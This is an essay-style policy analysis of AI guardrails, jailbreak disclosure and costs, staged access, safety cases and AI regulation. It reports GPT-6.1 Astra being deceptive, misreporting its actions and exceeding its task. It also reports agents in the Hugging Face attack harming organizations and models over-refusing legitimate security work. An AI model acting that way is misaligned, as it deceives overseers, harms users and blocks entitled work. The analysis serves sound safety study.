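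But a company can only fix the failures it hears about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has experience of this from the researchers' side. People who look for jailbreaks to misuse them have no reason to report them. The failures a company learns from also harm members of the public, who usually haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

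Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that keeping a model in the laboratory would leave many of its flaws undiscovered, and that companies can build reporting channels, as Anthropic has begun to do for Fable 5. This is a good reason to release a model to some users, but it doesn't show that the first release has to reach everyone, because a few thousand closely monitored users could reveal many of the same problems. Rare failures, however, may appear only after millions of conversations.

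### Does a bypass matter if other tools do the same?

A jailbreak that produces only what a search engine or another model would provide gives an attacker no new capability. On this view, a developer should judge its guardrails by what a bypass adds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this idea by prioritizing advance preparation for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it called the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal minor.

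The argument works for a single comparison but can fail over a series of them. If each new model gives attackers 5% more help than the best one already available, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. But after 20 such releases, attackers have about 2.65 times as much help as at the start (1.05²⁰). Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with books and a search engine before capable chatbots existed. That would show the total increase, but it would also hold each developer responsible for help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

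Comparing tools is also little help in judging harm to the user. An agent that deletes its owner's database or forwards private emails to a stranger does the same harm whether or not another company's agent would have done so too. Capability gain is therefore a reasonable measure of the risk from misuse by the user, but a poor one for prompt injection and for agents that exceed their task.

### Do guardrails only need to make attacks expensive?

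A guardrail is good enough if an attack is more trouble than it is worth to the attacker, just as most people consider locks worth having even though they don't stop every burglar. Many people would give up long before the seven hours that an AISI expert needed to find one biological-misuse jailbreak. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave, who has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade, was fairly pessimistic "until recently" about whether effective defences were possible.

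How much an attack must cost to deter someone depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by random search would cost at least $14,000. That would stop a curious teenager, but the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, so one payment would have covered the search several times over. A state has a much larger budget. Whoever finds the jailbreak can also share it, so the next attacker pays almost nothing.

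Making a guardrail slower and harder to bypass helps more when the developer can act during the delay. If an attack takes seven hours and hundreds of attempts, the developer has time to notice and close the account. If a jailbreak spreads online, the people who can fix it can see it too. Neither response works once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. Delay is also less useful against harm that needs only one successful attack, because fixing the guardrail the next day would be too late.

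### Who pays for over-blocking?

Stricter guardrails also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July when closed models refused to help with part of its investigation. A security team may have only hours to respond, while an attacker can wait or switch models. If defenders use a capability more than attackers do, blocking it for both could make everyone less safe.

This is a better argument for accurate guardrails than for weak ones. Anthropic reduced the number of harmless biology requests Fable 5 blocks by updating the classifier rather than removing it. Sandboxes and narrow permissions also cause little of this kind of over-blocking, because they limit where an agent can act and don't depend on judging a question's purpose. A developer could therefore loosen a refusal rule that blocks too many engineers and still keep its agents away from production databases.

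However, accurate guardrails take time to build, and until they exist, people will be affected by the mistakes of less accurate ones. A developer can give vetted defenders looser access, but many of the people who protect small hospitals and local governments don't have a security team that could apply for it. They will mostly use the public version, so over-blocking will still hinder their work even when vetted access is available.

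### The case for proof before release

The case for waiting starts with harms that nobody can undo, such as an epidemic. Learning from a mistake like that is worth much less than learning from one that can be repaired, such as deleting a database that has a backup. OpenAI's criterion of "instantaneous or irremediable" harm covers these permanent harms.

Suppose a month's delay would cost a company and its users $500 million in lost benefits, and releasing now carries some chance of causing $100 billion in harm. If that chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $100 million and release looks sensible, but at 1% it is $1 billion and waiting looks better. Current tests can't reliably distinguish between these two probabilities. People who favour release tend to treat that uncertainty as a reason not to assume the worst, while people who want proof of safety first think the developer should have to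 reduce it.

Broad release is harder to reverse for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Testing these models' guardrails at release is of little use, since altered versions of popular models appear within three days. The developer has to consider what the model could do if it never refused a request.

The weakest model also matters. If several models can give equally useful help, an attacker's cost is the lowest of their prices:

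attacker's cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

In FAR.AI's tests, the lowest cost of breaking a model's guardrails was $58. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would have left that figure unchanged, while raising Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the level of the other two models would have increased it more than 200-fold. This favours a minimum standard for every developer over exceptional efforts by one. But when the strongest model can do something the others can't, its own guardrails are decisive.

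The main practical objection is that testing can't prove a model safe. To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is no higher than p, testers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure. Showing that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 such trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and they won't, because attackers deliberately use the model in ways the testers didn't try.

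Developers can partly avoid this problem by limiting what the system can do. Engineers can check that a sandbox has no route to the outside, whereas no test can show that a model will never try to send private files to a stranger. Such checks cover only some harms, because a chatbot can explain something dangerous to its user without a network connection.

Waiting to release a model also doesn't protect against what happens inside the company. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that model theft and misalignment are much larger problems than misuse through a company's API. The Hugging Face attack supports the concern about misalignment. A research model that OpenAI had never released was behind most of it, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack.

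### Tegmark's warning about code and the internet

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made an early case for caution in an April 2023 essay for *Time*. He listed what he described as conventional advice for avoiding an uncontrolled surge in AI abilities. The advice was not to teach a powerful AI to code, because that would help it improve itself, and not to connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people or gain power. He argued that the industry had already ignored this advice.

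Tegmark's warning was more about loss of control than jailbreaks, and the models of 2023 were too weak to test it. Later events support parts of it. Agents that reached the internet in 2026 attacked real organizations, and Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still direct that work, so it isn't the uncontrolled self-improvement he feared, but both Anthropic and OpenAI now want limits on AI that builds its own successors.

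One reply is that following the advice would have removed much of what makes the models useful. Search gives them current information, and they need to be able to code to repair software flaws. Security teams would also have lacked the tools they now use. Another reply is that connecting weak models early let companies discover prompt injection and careless agents while the damage was still limited. This is also the argument for iterative deployment.

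A third reply is that "connected" covers very different arrangements. An agent can read saved copies of web pages without being able to send anything out, or write code in a sandbox without credentials for any live system. OpenAI has adopted part of Tegmark's advice in this narrower form. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models "with no live internet access". The agents in the Hugging Face attack were not meant to be connected either, so OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the new system. It still gives released products internet access once the model has passed a safety review.

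### Staged access for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Staged access is a compromise between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Anthropic used it for Mythos 5, and OpenAI used it for the Daybreak Blue configuration of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, then extended its monitoring to all uses of the model involving tools. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs adequate guardrails during development as well as before release.

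The main benefit is that defenders have time to find and repair flaws before a larger group can exploit them. The developer can also watch a small number of users closely. Those users have a version that refuses less, so it blocks fewer of their legitimate requests.

The time is useful only if defenders can get access to the model. Developers choosing partners tend to start with large organizations they already know and can check. Small companies, volunteer maintainers of public software and independent researchers are harder to vet, although much of the world's software depends on them. Foreign defenders can also lose access for political reasons. On June 26, the US government let Mythos 5 return, but only for a set of US organizations.

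Restricted models can leak in several ways, and the consequences differ. Someone can steal a vetted user's login, or an employee can misuse it. If 100 organizations each had a 1% chance of this in a year, and the events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer can limit the damage by closing the account once it notices. If someone steals the model's weights, its trained parameters, closing accounts won't stop them from using it. A rival can also train another model on the model's answers, which is called distillation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger protection against weight theft and distillation.

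A jailbreak of the public version can also undermine staged access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use some of the capabilities Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users. Developers who stage access therefore still need strong guardrails on the public version, unless it runs on a less capable model.

Anthropic has kept the two-version approach. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). At the end of that month, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the announcement, adds that Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse.

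### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, but the company shelved the release in September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user.

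Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. These failures have little to do with jailbreaks, since a model that refused every dangerous request could still have changed the wrong files and then reported that everything had gone as planned. FAR.AI's standard covers only misuse, so meeting it would not have ruled out these failures.

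The decision protected customers who would have given the model long tasks and relied on its own report of the results. It also denied them a more capable assistant, and Jain acknowledged that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a "trade-off". Customers still had GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

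OpenAI's November post lists GPT-6.1 Astra among models it holds back when it needs more time, though headlines called the release cancelled. Jain described the bar in general terms and gave no score, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether a later version has improved. The case shows that a company can refuse to ship a valuable product on safety grounds. It is weaker evidence that companies will do so consistently, because OpenAI chose both the bar and when to apply it, and did so under intense public scrutiny.

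Jain also told CNBC that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower bar for internal use is reasonable while researchers are still learning what a model does, but it means containment has to work for the models that failed the test for release.

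### Could a safety case provide the proof?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For an email assistant, the main claim might be that a stranger's message can't make it send private data to an outsider. The developer would divide this into smaller claims:

- ordinary software, not the model, decides which recipients are allowed
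- no other route lets data out, including links and images
- attackers who adapted their methods for a stated number of hours failed to get data out
- if the limits fail, monitoring detects the leak quickly enough to stop most of it

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can see where it is missing. This approach is more demanding than reporting a refusal rate, because the developer has to explain why the test results apply to real use. It is also more flexible than a fixed benchmark, since an assistant that only reads public pages needs a much simpler argument.

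OpenAI proposed steps in this direction on September 29, 2026. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend attacking one's own sandboxes to find gaps, keeping agents' records where nobody can alter them, and setting alerts that automatically pause a run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities emerge as models grow. The guidelines didn't cover internal or public deployment, so they were not a test for release.

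By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. An aircraft manufacturer also writes its own safety case, but an outside regulator must accept it before the aircraft can carry passengers.

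### What the law requires now

The table compares the main rules in Europe and the United States.

| Rule | What developers have to do | Does it set a tested level of protection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | No fixed level: companies that sign the code set their own limits on acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | No |
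| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties to California's, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois' law | A framework modelled on California's | No common test in the California model |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | No |

The European rules come closest to a requirement for working guardrails. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. Companies that sign the code of practice also commit to deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and to not releasing a model that exceeds that limit. Two companies can comply with very different limits, but the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Shortly before that date, OpenAI explained how its practices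 fit the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

California took a different approach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. The aim is to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules. A company with weak guardrails can comply if it describes them honestly and follows its own plan. The disclosure is still useful because regulators and customers can compare what companies promise, and false statements can bring penalties.

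Singer and colleagues write that California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). These frameworks give developers fairly consistent duties across states, but they also repeat the gap in California's approach.

The White House accord of September 29 is weaker than any of these laws because nobody can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor can still find problems a company has missed, but an audit is only as strict as the standard it uses. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned, according to InfoCom, that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

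### Would stricter rules set a real test?

In November 2026, experts convened by California's governor recommended that the state go further by setting baseline standards, requiring independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and gaining the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These recommendations are not law, but the state has already passed laws on independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors. It is therefore preparing auditors and verifiers before it has decided what standards models must meet.

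The draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would probably not let the government block an agent that repeatedly deleted customers' databases.

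In a November 30 essay, Amodei went further and proposed that authorities be able to stop the training or release of a model that reaches a given level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The standards would require a tested level of protection and would be stricter for more capable models. He also wants states to be free to set stronger rules in most areas, but the draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

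The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests but worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they may lack force and that reluctant companies could game the required risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its actual policy. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulator and that large companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks testing isn't enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

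Others would rather rely on disclosure and the courts. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal for a federal law, would make developers publish how they evaluate and reduce severe risks, but wouldn't regulate development itself. People harmed by an AI system could sue under existing law. This approach avoids writing a technical standard into law that may soon be out of date, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum. Liability works best when a court can put a price on the harm and the company can afford to pay it. Amodei also wants to keep liability, but argues that it isn't enough alone.

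On November 30, OpenAI also called for developers to show that they have adequate guardrails before passing each new level of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company has decided to publish its perplexity results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. But perplexity only indicates when a developer needs stronger guardrails, and separate tests would have to establish whether it has them. The Next Web, in a critique cited by Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a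 company that ignored it.
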